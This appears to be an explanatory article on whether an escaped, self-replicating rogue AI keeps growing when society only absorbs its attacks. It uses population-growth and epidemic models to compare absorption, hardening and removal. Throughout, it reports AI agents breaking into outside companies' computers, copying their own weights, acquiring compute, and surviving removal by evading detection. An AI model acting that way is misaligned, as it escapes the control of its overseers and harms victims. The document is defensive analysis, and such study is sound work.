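# Whether a rogue AI can keep growing while society only absorbs its attacks

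## The argument and the terms it depends on

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own or corrupted goals and that no person or organisation controls. For years the idea was mainly theoretical, but the question of how a society would cope with such a system became practical in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside companies. The least demanding response is to treat a rogue AI like ordinary cybercrime by limiting the damage, restoring what the attacker destroyed and carrying on. The argument against this response is that repairing damage does nothing to the attacker, so an AI system that can turn what it takes into more money, computers and copies of itself will keep growing until someone shuts it down.

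### Weights, compute and copies

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a language model that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run a copy. Running a copy takes compute, meaning processing power that somebody must own, rent or hijack.

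A copy of an AI system has all the skills of the original once its weights are on a suitable machine, whereas a criminal gang has to find and teach its recruits. Here, a unit is a running system that can help add more running systems, and a rogue AI grows by adding units or improving them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, noted the further advantage that an AI system could copy itself onto every computer within its reach and then pool what all the copies learn. Bengio uses the phrase "potentially rogue AI" only for autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The definition above is wider because it doesn't require a rogue AI to be capable of that much harm.

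People also dispute the word "rogue". Haggstrom's *Going rogue* discusses an article whose title denied that OpenAI's models had gone rogue when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who objected that the agents in another case, at the AI company Anthropic, had done exactly what people told them to do. The objection bears more on who is to blame than on whether such an AI can keep growing. In *On the Loose*, a September 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that an agent does not need to want to live in order to protect its money, its access to compute and its copies, because losing them would hinder almost any long-running objective, including one a person assigned.

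### Which kind of event the argument concerns

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four kinds of event that news reports tend to conflate: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two have already happened, and he describes the other two as hypothetical but perhaps near.

An AI system breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's machines, as human hackers do every day. It breaks out when it leaves the closed environment its operators meant to keep it in. The Hugging Face attack involved both. Most of the other cases known by early August 2026 involved only breaking in, because the models already had internet access, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. An outside evaluator had provided it by mistake in some tests, and testers at the UK's AI Security Institute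 had provided it on purpose in theirs.

Full escape goes further than the Hugging Face case, in which the weights never left OpenAI's computers and the agents made no attempt to copy them or to find replacement compute. Somebody could in the end have stopped those agents by cutting power to the right machines. Ball contrasts this with a "self-sovereign" agent, a term he takes from the researcher Dawn Song. Such an agent makes its own decisions, obtains and pays for its own compute, adapts its methods as conditions change, and can move its weights between providers, so cutting the power in any one place would not stop it.

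The argument about growth concerns full escape. An agent that only breaks in or breaks out can do serious harm, but the harm ends when somebody notices and the developer shuts it down. Transformer reported that detection took at least several days in every case, and sometimes weeks or months. With insider infiltration, the difficulty would be finding the agent, whatever its size. An AI system working against an organisation from inside could run at that organisation's expense without earning anything, but the organisation could switch it off once it knew.

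### Absorption, hardening and removal

Suppose that an escaped agent attacks three freight companies through the same flaw in their booking software, locks their files and demands payment.

Alder, the first company, restores its files overnight from good backups and reopens in the morning. Birch installed a patch for the flaw a week earlier, so the attack fails. Cedar suffers the same damage as Alder but keeps records of the attack, traces the account meant to receive the ransom and the rented servers behind the intrusion, and gives all this to the police and the cloud provider. They freeze the account and close the servers.

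Alder's response is absorption. Its losses are small, but the agent still has the same money, servers and skills and can attack another company the next night. Birch's patch is hardening. It leaves the agent running but denies it income, and if enough companies do the same, the agent may not earn enough to pay for its compute. Only Cedar took part in removal, which leaves the agent with fewer running copies, less money or fewer computers. The word "resilience" covers both absorption and hardening, which causes much confusion because they affect the attacker so differently.

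The categories overlap a little in practice, because recovery can shrink a rogue AI somewhat or help it grow, depending on how the victims go about it. If the agent had been running copies of itself on Alder's servers, wiping the servers to restore them would have unintentionally removed part of the attacker. If Alder had paid the ransom to reopen sooner, the payment would have financed the next attack.

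Another difference is who can act. Alder and Birch needed no help, but Cedar could not have closed someone else's server. Reid and colleagues make a related point about agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. Control there no longer rests with any single organisation but depends on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. A society could easily end up absorbing attacks without deciding to, because absorbing them is what each victim can do alone.

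*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses related terms. Containment means halting an incident by denying the AI system the data centres, networks and power it depends on. Threat neutralisation means eliminating the AI system, and recovery means repairing the damage from both the incident and the countermeasures. Containment and neutralisation together are close to removal, and recovery is the same as absorption. The paper's "resilience" includes hardening, and also preparations that would make a drastic shutdown bearable, such as secure food and medicine supplies.

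### The argument in steps

1. An escaped agent can reinvest what it gains. Money buys compute, stolen passwords open further systems, and hijacked machines can run further copies.
2. Absorption acts on the damage and not on the agent. Restored files and settled insurance claims leave the agent's copies, money and skills where they were.
3. A larger or more capable agent does more damage.
4. The capacity to absorb damage is finite, since spare equipment, repair staff, money and public patience all run out.
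5. At some point, therefore, someone must remove the agent.

The argument relies on damage compounding. If damage doubles every three months, a society that can absorb a hundred times the present level will reach its limit in about twenty months. Doubling its capacity adds only three more months. On these assumptions, better backups only delay the point at which damage exceeds what society can absorb.

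The argument has a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak one is that absorption alone does not stop growth. This is nearly true by definition, because absorption means repair that does not touch the attacker, so it changes neither the rate at which units appear nor the rate at which they stop. The only exceptions are the leaks described above. The strong conclusion is that removal is unavoidable, and the five steps do not establish it. They leave out Birch. If hardening cuts the agent's income far enough, its numbers can fall even if nobody hunts it, so the premise that defence leaves the agent untouched holds for absorption but not for resilience as a whole. The first step also shows only that an agent can reinvest, and a business that reinvests all its income can still go bankrupt.

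### What the strong conclusion also needs

To keep growing, a rogue AI has to add units faster than it loses them. Units stop running even when nobody is pursuing them, because bills go unpaid, a cloud provider closes an account that looks fraudulent, or the owner of a hijacked machine reinstalls its software. Ball regards the cost of compute as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI, since a large model, unlike most software, is expensive to run. He expects escaped agents to compete for online piecework until its price barely covers their running costs. An agent earning that little has nothing left to reinvest. Crime may pay better, and he expects many agents to turn to it for that reason.

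Whether growth outpaces losses may also depend on the initial number of units. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies a concept from biology called the strong Allee effect, in which a population dies out below a critical size and grows above it because its members depend on cooperation. In the paper's model, the collective capability of AI agents rises with their number. If collaboration is strong enough, a large population grows while a small one declines, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of escaped agents. If it applies to them, a handful of escaped copies might die out even if no one tried to remove them, and defenders would only need to push the number below the threshold, not remove every copy. But a population that had looked harmless for months could start to grow after one large addition.

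The argument also depends on a high ceiling. The ceiling is the largest population of units that the available money, computers and vulnerable machines can support. If that population would do less damage than society can absorb, growth stops before absorption fails. Ball is unsure how high the ceiling is. He can imagine a future in which independent agents earn too little to be common, and another in which they spread at enormous scale and speed.

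Finally, the gains have to turn into power. A thousand units that earn just enough to keep running are a nuisance that ordinary policing might keep in check. Most writers on the subject worry about a much greater danger. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, describes it in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) as AI takeover, in which AI systems are in charge on Earth and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. To get from nuisance to takeover, the units would have to use money and compute to gain better capabilities, influence over people or control of physical systems, not just to run more units.

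Showing that someone must remove the agent also does not show that anyone can. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. A plan for removal is no use in the impossible cases, which can only be prevented. So if removal is necessary, it has to happen while it is still feasible.

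### Rival positions

Some writers would remove a rogue AI as early as possible, before it can spread. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and that lifting containment before eliminating the threat puts everyone back where they started. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players took months to unplug servers worldwide. Afterwards they largely agreed that the AI, by then hiding on a few computers, would rebuild its power. The exercise illustrates the fear but is weak evidence for it, because it reflects the players' judgement about an imagined superintelligence.

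Others would harden computer systems until a rogue AI can no longer grow. Sourbut observes that cyberattacks already cost trillions of dollars a year but that the damage is largely manageable, in good part because defenders find and patch flaws at least as soon as attackers find them. On this view, a rogue AI is a stronger version of a familiar attacker, and the way to beat it is to leave it too few victims and machines to keep growing.

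The remaining position accepts a low, stable population of escaped agents as a permanent feature of the internet. Ball comes closest to it. He considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, compares their arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem, and thinks people should both fight them and seek a kind of symbiosis with them. Laws and institutions would then have to make honest work pay better than crime for these agents, which helps only if their numbers stay low as the models improve.

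## Growth models: what absorption leaves unchanged

Ecologists have long used equations to describe how additions and losses change an animal population, and a few researchers now apply such equations to AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. *Ecology of AI Agents*, by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, bears most directly on rogue AI because it models agents that break into computers to run more agents. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and do not offer its numbers as predictions, but it is useful because its equation has few enough terms to work out how each kind of defence affects each one.

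### Additions and losses

The model counts units, so moving weights to a new server adds one only if another system then starts running there. A controlling agent and its helpers count as one unit if they act as one system. According to Crawley and Tanaka, agents could add a unit by stealing the access keys to a commercial model, installing an open-weight model on a hijacked machine, copying their own weights to an outside server, or recruiting an AI system that is already running.

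Time passes in rounds, and a round is the average time that an attempt to add units takes. Three quantities describe what happens in it:

- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that each existing unit adds after a success.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of existing units that stop running during the round, for whatever reason.

On average, N units add κpN units and lose μN in a round, so the population changes by N × (κp − μ).

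Suppose 100 units each make one attempt per round, 30% of attempts succeed, each success adds one unit, and a fifth of all units stop running each round. The population gains 30 units and loses 20, ending the round at 110. In the next round it gains 33 and loses 22. Growth is exponential because gains and losses are both proportional to the number of units.

The population grows when κp is larger than μ, so p has to exceed μ/κ, which is 0.20 in the example. Epidemiologists use a threshold of the same form to judge whether an infection will spread. As long as every unit works alone, the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because gains and losses are both proportional to it. With p at 0.19, a million units would dwindle just as a hundred would.

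### What each defence changes

If every victim restores its files overnight and pays no ransom, the 100 units still become 110, because the equation has no term for victims' recovery. If hardening halves p to 0.15, the population gains 15 units, loses 20 and falls to 95, even though hardening removes no running copies. Raising the removal rate μ from 0.20 to 0.35 instead also gives 95.

| Defence | Effect on the growth equation | Other effects |
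| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption | None | Raises the number of units that society can withstand |
| Hardening | Lowers p | Lowers the ceiling, since fewer machines and accounts are open to attack |
| Removal | Raises μ | Cuts the present number of units |

Absorption has the two small exceptions noted earlier, since wiping a hijacked server raises μ slightly and a ransom pays for more units.

A single raid that closes 90 of 100 units reduces their number but not their growth rate. It leaves p, κ and μ unchanged, so the remaining ten are back at 100 after a little more than three doublings. A raid has a lasting effect only if the hunt continues afterwards or if the survivors are too few to sustain themselves. When units work alone, there is no minimum number they need to sustain themselves.

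### How collaboration creates a critical size

Crawley and Tanaka then let the units cooperate on one shared attempt in each round, so p depends on the number of units. They model the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. The units have to find an opening, gain access, obtain a model and a machine to run it on, start the new unit and check that it works. At each step they can take several actions, only some of which can lead to success.

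Searching one level deeper multiplies the number of paths, so the work grows exponentially with depth. Each extra level, by assumption, resolves the same fraction of the attempts that would otherwise have failed. A larger group can divide the paths among its members and share what they find, which lets it search deeper, but each new level costs several times as much as the last. The chance of success therefore rises with the size of the group, and rises slowly:

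p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

In this formula, p₀ is the chance of success at a tested group size N₀. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, sets how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows.

In the paper's example, a group of 16 units succeeds 10% of the time, the threshold μ/κ is 0.20, and β is 0.035. Sixteen units have only half the success rate they need, so their number falls. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%, which brings p to 0.12 at 32 units and 0.14 at 64. The population breaks even when the chance of failure has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80:

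N = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

The strong Allee effect therefore produces a critical size of about 463 units. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would correctly find that they could not sustain a population, but the test would not show whether 500 could. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to enlarge their agent populations gradually, in controlled environments, and to re-estimate the critical size for each new model.

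The 463 figure is very sensitive to its inputs, because the formula raises a ratio to roughly the 29th power. OpenAI has published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing exploits for known software flaws, and Crawley and Tanaka fitted β values between 0.025 and 0.069 to them. With everything else in the example held fixed, the critical size ranges from about 1,780 units at the lowest β to about 90 at the highest. This calculation and the others below that vary the example are not in the paper. The fits are also weak evidence, since each uses three data points and the test did not ask agents to add units.

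The same sensitivity can also help defenders. If removal raised μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.25, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. If hardening halved the success rate of 16 units to 5%, it would rise to about 2,200. Either change would make a growing population of 1,000 shrink, as would a raid that cut it to 400. Absorption leaves the critical size at 463. If better models raised the success rate of 16 units from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall to about 90, and a shrinking group of 200 would start to grow.

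### When more units stop helping

These results depend on p continuing to rise as units are added, and Crawley and Tanaka work through cases in which it rises less smoothly. If units duplicate some of each other's work, the critical size in the example becomes 1,714. If all results have to pass through a bottleneck, such as one coordinating agent, useful work levels off. The critical size is then about 550, and no population grows if β is below about 0.026. If extra units get in each other's way, a population grows only if it has between about 761 and 2,610 units, and a larger one shrinks.

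Tanaka's own laboratory has some evidence of crowding. Its researchers found that groups of agents do best within a certain range of sizes and tend to split into rival camps above it, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* gives the best size as 16 in a game where each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. The writer Ramez Naam is also sceptical that large swarms bring dramatic gains in capability (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026).

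The flag game is not a close match for breaking into computers, because its agents have to agree, whereas a group looking for a flaw needs only one member to find it. An overcrowded population can also split into smaller teams or leave some units idle, and Crawley and Tanaka point out that useful work would then level off rather than fall. The levelling-off case, with its critical size of about 550, therefore seems a better guess for escaped agents than the case in which large populations shrink.

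### How long absorption holds out

Once a population is growing, its doubling time follows from the equation. It is about 0.69/(κp − μ) rounds, or roughly seven rounds for the 100 units that gain 30 and lose 20. Let society's limit be the largest number of units whose damage it can repair as fast as they cause it. The time until the population reaches that limit is then

doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ starting number of units)

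This formula is simple arithmetic, not a result from Crawley and Tanaka's paper. If 100 units escape and society can withstand 100,000, the population has to grow a thousandfold to reach that limit, which takes about ten doublings. Ten doublings take 50 days if the population doubles every five days, and 40 months if it doubles every four months.

Doubling society's capacity to absorb attacks adds only one doubling time to the wait before the AI exceeds it. A tenfold increase adds only 3.3 doubling times, as does a single raid that removes nine out of ten units. Slowing the growth helps much more. If hardening or removal halves the growth rate, κp − μ, the doubling time doubles and the wait goes from 40 months to 80.

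A population could instead grow by a constant number of units, for example if a criminal group launched the same number of agents every month and the agents added none themselves. Doubling society's capacity to absorb attacks would then roughly double the time until attacks exceeded it. In practice the population would also lose units, and it would level off where launches and losses balance. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI agents that employees run without their company's approval, includes a model in which the stock of unapproved software levels off in this way when people add to it at a steady rate and the company retires a fixed share each month. If some of the software consists of agents that create more, the stock can grow without limit unless the company retires a larger share each month than the stock adds to itself. The parameter values are illustrative, but the threshold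 has the same form as μ/κ.

Of the four cases, absorption can succeed permanently only in the one where growth has a ceiling. The table compares this case with the other three, all starting with 100 units. It models the ceiling with the standard S-shaped curve, in which growth slows near the limit.

| Type of growth | Time to 100,000 units | Time to 200,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 4 months, no ceiling | 40 months | 44 months |
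| Adds 2,500 units every month | 40 months | 80 months |
| Doubles every 4 months at first, ceiling of 150,000 | 46 months | Never |
| Doubles every 4 months at first, ceiling of 50,000 | Never | Never |

With the ceiling at 150,000, a society that can withstand 100,000 units is overwhelmed only six months later than it would be with no ceiling, because the population grows almost freely until it gets close to the ceiling. A society that can withstand 200,000 is never overwhelmed. Extra capacity to absorb damage therefore helps little until society's limit is just below the ceiling, when it helps a great deal.

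In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand (2025) imagined about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, a million early in 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year, with bottlenecks that make further growth difficult past some "saturation" level. The numbers are a guess, but the scenario is useful as a warning that a ceiling that holds for one model may not hold for the next. Its jump to a million comes when a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the earlier rogue AIs. The real ceiling depends mostly on how much compute a rogue AI could rent, buy or hijack.

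The formula also treats every unit as equally harmful. If each unit did twice the damage, a limit of 100,000 units would fall to 50,000, and the population would reach it one doubling time sooner. If the damage each unit could do doubled as fast as the population, the population would reach the limit in half the time.

### Scarcity and detection

Crawley and Tanaka hold κ constant, which means that compute, stolen passwords and recruitable systems never become scarce. A simulator built by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Using results from Anthropic's Claude Opus, it produced 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Starting from one copy, that is a doubling about every 53 minutes, and at this rate 100 units would become 100,000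 in less than nine hours.

The experiments behind the simulator were easier than real attacks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. But each target had one simple flaw and no further defences. Opus was also installing a smaller open-weight model, whose own success rate against the same target was only 19%. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. The simulator's figure is best read as an upper bound on speed.

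The collaborative version of the model also assumes that a joint success adds units in proportion to the size of the group. This fits a stolen key that lets every unit start another copy, but not a hijacked server with room for 50 copies, however many units helped break in. If the population made one attempt per round, gained 50 units from each success and lost a fifth of its units per round, it could never exceed 250 even if every attempt succeeded. Growth beyond that would need larger gains per success or several attempts at once, so the assumption of proportional gains may matter more than the value of β.

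The model also holds the loss fraction μ constant, although a larger population might be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ rise with N as an extension. In their example, p is about 0.28 at 10,000 units, so growth would stop at that size if easier detection had raised μ/κ to 0.28 by then.

μ could also fall over time. Independent researcher Andrew Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, compares safeguards with antibiotics, which clear susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to seed later infections. If agents differ in how well they hide and pass the difference on to their copies, removal leaves behind the agents that are hardest to find. Cadotte also shows that two lineages that would each shrink alone can grow together, for example when one supplies passwords and the other compute. Crawley and Tanaka's model leaves this out because it keeps the mix of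 agents fixed as the population grows.

### Averages and changing speed

The equation describes averages, which mean little when only a few units exist. A line started by a single unit with the odds of the first example (30% to add a unit, 20% to stop) would die out more often than not, even though the average population grows. With ten such units acting independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is at most about 2%. A rogue AI's first days may therefore depend a good deal on luck, and a handful of early shutdowns can matter more than the equation suggests.

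With collaboration, the doubling time also shortens as the population grows. In the example, p rises from 0.28 at 10,000 units to 0.39 at a million, and the doubling time falls by more than half. A forecast that keeps the early doubling time would overestimate how long absorption lasts.

Another weakness of doubling time is that it combines how long a cycle takes with how much the cycle adds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains this for AI systems that improve themselves. A process that doubles in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples in two. Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the cycles keep getting shorter. Crawley and Tanaka keep the length of a round fixed, so their population's growth can accelerate only until it reaches a minimum doubling time. Agents that learned to break in faster would lower that minimum.

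Nobody has measured p, κ or μ for a population of escaped agents. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but that its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. They do not claim that any existing population is near a critical size.

### A steady supply of new escapes

The equation also starts with one group of escaped agents and assumes no others escape later. Cadotte considers continuing escapes, using the example of a company whose coding agents are allowed to copy themselves to divide up large tasks. A small fraction of the copies start running outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these copies fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every escaped lineage eventually dies out. But new escapes can still keep the total number of escaped agents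 from falling.

If each escaped agent leaves an average of b successors per generation, with b below 1, and F new agents escape in each generation, the escaped population settles at F/(1 − b). With 100 escapes per generation, it settles at 500 if b is 0.8 and at 200 if b is 0.5. Even if defenders shut down every escaped agent within a generation and none left a successor, 100 would be running at any time. If the permitted population doubles every generation and the same fraction escapes, the escaped population eventually doubles every generation too, even though every escaped lineage is shrinking.

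Raising μ above the threshold therefore prevents runaway growth but does not bring the number of rogue agents to zero. Getting closer to zero requires fewer escapes, which depends on the developers and operators of AI systems rather than the people hunting escaped copies. Until then, somebody has to repair the damage the remaining agents do. Absorption suits this task because the damage stays at a level society can plan for.

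## Epidemic models: when patching alone ends an outbreak

The growth equation leaves out a limit that epidemic models include. Every machine that an agent hijacks or an owner patches leaves fewer machines for the next attack. Epidemiologists developed these models for infectious diseases, and since the early 1990s computer scientists have used them to study computer viruses and worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

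The models cover only growth by hijacking computers. A rogue AI that rents its servers doesn't need vulnerable machines to run on, so patching would affect it only by reducing what it earns from crime.

### What happens to a machine after cleaning

The two standard models differ in whether a cleaned machine can catch the same infection again. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), it can. This fits a program that a reboot clears from memory without closing the flaw that let it in. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), the cleaned machine is immune, as it would be if the owner also installed the patch. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, compares SIS to flu and SIR to mumps. "Removed" means only that a machine has left the epidemic and doesn't imply that anyone pursued the attacker.

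Let i be the share of machines that are infected. Suppose each infected machine would infect h others per day if all the others were vulnerable, and owners clean a fraction c of the infected machines per day. The SIS model is then a single equation:

change in i per day = h × i × (1 − i) − c × i

The first term counts new infections and shrinks as fewer vulnerable machines remain. An infected machine stays infected for 1/c days on average, so the reproduction number is R = h/c. In the growth equation, this is κp/μ, or 1.5 for the 100 units that gain 30 and lose 20 per round. R measures how many machines each infected machine infects on average, but not how quickly, so infections from a worm with an R of 4 could double in minutes or in months.

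If R is below 1, the infection dies out, and if R is above 1, it grows until it covers a share 1 − 1/R of the machines. With h at 0.4 and c at 0.1, R is 4 and the infection settles at 75%, which is called the endemic equilibrium. At that level only a quarter of the attempts reach a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine causes 0.1 new infections a day, which replaces the 10% of infected machines that owners clean each day. The infection will eventually end by chance, when every machine happens to be clean at the same moment, but Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that this could take as long as the age of the universe.

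The SIR model also tracks the vulnerable share, s:

change in s per day = −h × s × i

change in i per day = h × s × i − c × i

Nothing adds to s, so it can only fall. Infections grow while s is above 1/R and shrink afterwards. With the same numbers, they peak when s has fallen to 25%. By the end, about 98% of the machines have been infected at some point, and none still are. An outbreak can end without anyone cleaning faster than before, because too few machines are left to infect.

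Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM were among the first to apply such models to computer viruses, in 1991. Their SIS model treats all machines as about equally well connected. It predicts a threshold below which a virus cannot spread and a plateau in infections above it, as White, Kephart and Chess (1995) summarise in *Computer Viruses*. In their simulation of 100 machines, the virus spread five times as fast as owners removed it, and the formula puts the plateau for that case at 80 infected machines. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, a 1993 paper from the same line of work, argued that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents because many were below the threshold.

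### How many machines owners have to patch

If owners patch a share v of all machines before the infection arrives, attempts on those machines fail and the effective reproduction number is R × (1 − v). It falls below 1 once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. That threshold is half of all machines if R is 2, three quarters if R is 4 and 94% if R is 16.

If R is again 4 and owners patch 70% of the machines, the effective number is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the infection still spreads. In the SIS model it settles at 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17% of the unpatched machines, which is 5% of all machines. In the SIR model it infects about 31% of the unpatched machines in total and then disappears. Patching another 6% of all machines would prevent the outbreak in either model.

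Patching below the threshold still helps a great deal. In the SIS case it cuts the infected share from 75% to 5% and lengthens the early doubling time from 2.3 days to 35 days. But the endemic level rises quickly with R. If R went from 4 to 6 with patching still at 70%, the infected share of all machines would go from 5% to 13%.

Researchers have started to estimate R for attacks that pass from one AI agent to another. In 12 large simulation runs, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that agents infected early on each passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. Taken at face value, these averages mean that immunising 23% to 52% of the agents would stop the spread. But each model had only three runs and 19 to 30 early infections, and one agent that infected 19 others raised one model's average.

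*AgentWorm* (2026) gives a much bleaker projection. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that 40% of attacks succeed, so an infected agent causes two new infections per cycle at first. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infection settles at about 95% of agents. The paper calls the figure of two R₀, but R₀ usually counts all the infections an agent causes before it is cleaned. An infected agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average, so the usual R₀ is 40, and stopping the attack would take immunity in 97.5% of agents. The projection is severe mostly because it assumes that cleaning is rare. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents per cycle, R₀ would be 4.

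### Patching without cleaning

R has the cleaning rate, c, in its denominator, so it grows without limit as c approaches zero. A patch closes the flaw a program used to enter a machine, but it doesn't necessarily delete the program. If defenders only protect clean machines, c is zero, and the infected share cannot fall however many machines they patch.

Suppose a worm has infected ten of a million vulnerable machines, and each infected machine infects one other per hour while nearly all machines are still vulnerable. Owners start patching clean machines immediately, but nobody cleans the infected ones. The table shows solutions to the SIR equations with a patching term added and the cleaning rate set to zero.

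| Patching rate (share of clean machines per hour) | Time to patch half the clean machines, without the worm | Machines infected at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 hours | 463,000 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 90,000 |
| 20% | 3.5 hours | 1,500 |

Patching four times as fast cuts the final number of infected machines about 300-fold. In every row, the spread stops because no clean, unpatched machines remain, but infected machines stay infected. If the same attacker later found a new flaw, it could start from 463,000 machines instead of ten, a head start of more than 15 doublings.

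The outbreak therefore ends only if infected machines are cleaned or taken out of use, which can happen through ordinary reboots, reinstallations and replacements without anyone searching for the infection. Once no machines are left to infect, any steady loss will eventually bring the number infected to zero. If 1% of the infected machines dropped out each day, the 463,000 would halve every 69 days, and the last would be gone after about three and a half years. A program that survives reboots, or copies itself elsewhere before the owner reinstalls the system, would last longer.

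The "two-factor" model in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) has one term for infected machines that owners clean or disconnect and another for clean machines that owners patch. Patching speeds up as more machines become infected, because people hear about the worm. These responses by owners are one factor, and the other is congestion, since the worm's traffic overloads routers and slows its spread. In the paper's main example, the worm initially spreads 16 times as fast as owners clean infected machines. The number of infected machines peaks and then declines, which matched the record of the Code Red worm of July 2001 better than a model without cleaning or patching. If the cleaning term is zero, nothing in the equation reduces the number of infected machines, so it never declines.

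Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to fit that one outbreak, so the match is weak evidence that the model would predict another. The match does support their point that models without countermeasures overestimate how far a worm spreads. They expected human countermeasures to eliminate every worm eventually, but these included cleaning and disconnecting machines as well as patching.

Later botnet models differ on the same point. *IoT Security* (2018) models Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other household devices by trying common passwords. Each bot tries at most ten of 62 username and password pairs on a device, so it has about a 15% chance of guessing the right one. The basic equation has a fixed pool of vulnerable devices and no cleaning, so every device in the pool eventually joins the botnet. In *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless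 IoT Networks* (2019), the bot-free share of devices rises sharply as soon as patching begins. "Patching" there must include cleaning, meaning that bots are turned back into clean devices. Each further increase in the bot-free share costs the defender more than the one before.

### Networks with hubs

The models so far assume that every machine can infect every other. Zou and colleagues regard this as accurate for a worm like Code Red, which tries internet addresses at random. Email viruses spread only between correspondents, and the spread of a rogue AI that used stolen passwords or sent malicious instructions to other agents would also depend on which systems are connected. Infections spread more slowly when connections are mostly local. White and colleagues found that when people share software mostly within small circles, growth can be close to linear rather than exponential.

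Hubs have the opposite effect. In a scale-free network, most machines have few links and a few, the hubs, have very many. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, 2001) showed that the SIS model has no threshold in a large network of this kind, which seemed to rule out ending an infection by cleaning or patching machines at random. Hubs catch the infection often and pass it on to many other machines, so even an infection that spreads poorly persists.

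The same calculation also shows that the damage is limited. For a network with six links per machine on average, the infected share is roughly 2 × exp(−1/(3x)), where x is the infection rate per link divided by the cleaning rate. This gives about 7% at x = 0.1 and about 0.25% at x = 0.05. If every machine had exactly six links, the infection would die out in both cases, because the simple threshold would be x = 0.17. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the result to explain why the viruses of the late 1990s typically survived at very low levels for 6 to 14 months, even though anti-virus software was usually available within weeks.

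Three objections weaken the claim that there is no threshold:

- The result relies on reinfection. eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reports this criticism from a researcher named Lloyd, whose own work with a colleague reached somewhat different conclusions.
- It holds for networks of unlimited size. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) points out that any finite network has a threshold above zero.
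- It depends on random wiring. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that the clustering of real networks such as the internet protects them.

A more general result replaces the average number of links with λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of a table that has a row and a column for every machine, with a 1 wherever two machines are linked and a 0 elsewhere. λ₁ is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. Chakrabarti and colleagues, extending a 2003 paper by the same group, showed that an SIS infection dies out if the cleaning rate is more than λ₁ times the infection rate per link. When every machine has the same number of links, λ₁ equals that number and the rule reduces to Kephart and White's.

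They tested the rule on simulated and real networks by infecting every node and letting the infection run for up to 10,000 steps. The infection died out below the threshold and persisted above it. The averages in the table are calculated from their counts of nodes and links.

| Network | Average links per node | λ₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random network of 256 nodes | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| One hub with 10,000 satellites | 2.0 | 100 |
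| Networks that make up the internet (Oregon data) | 5.7 | 75.2 |
| Email addresses at Enron | 21.5 | 118.4 |

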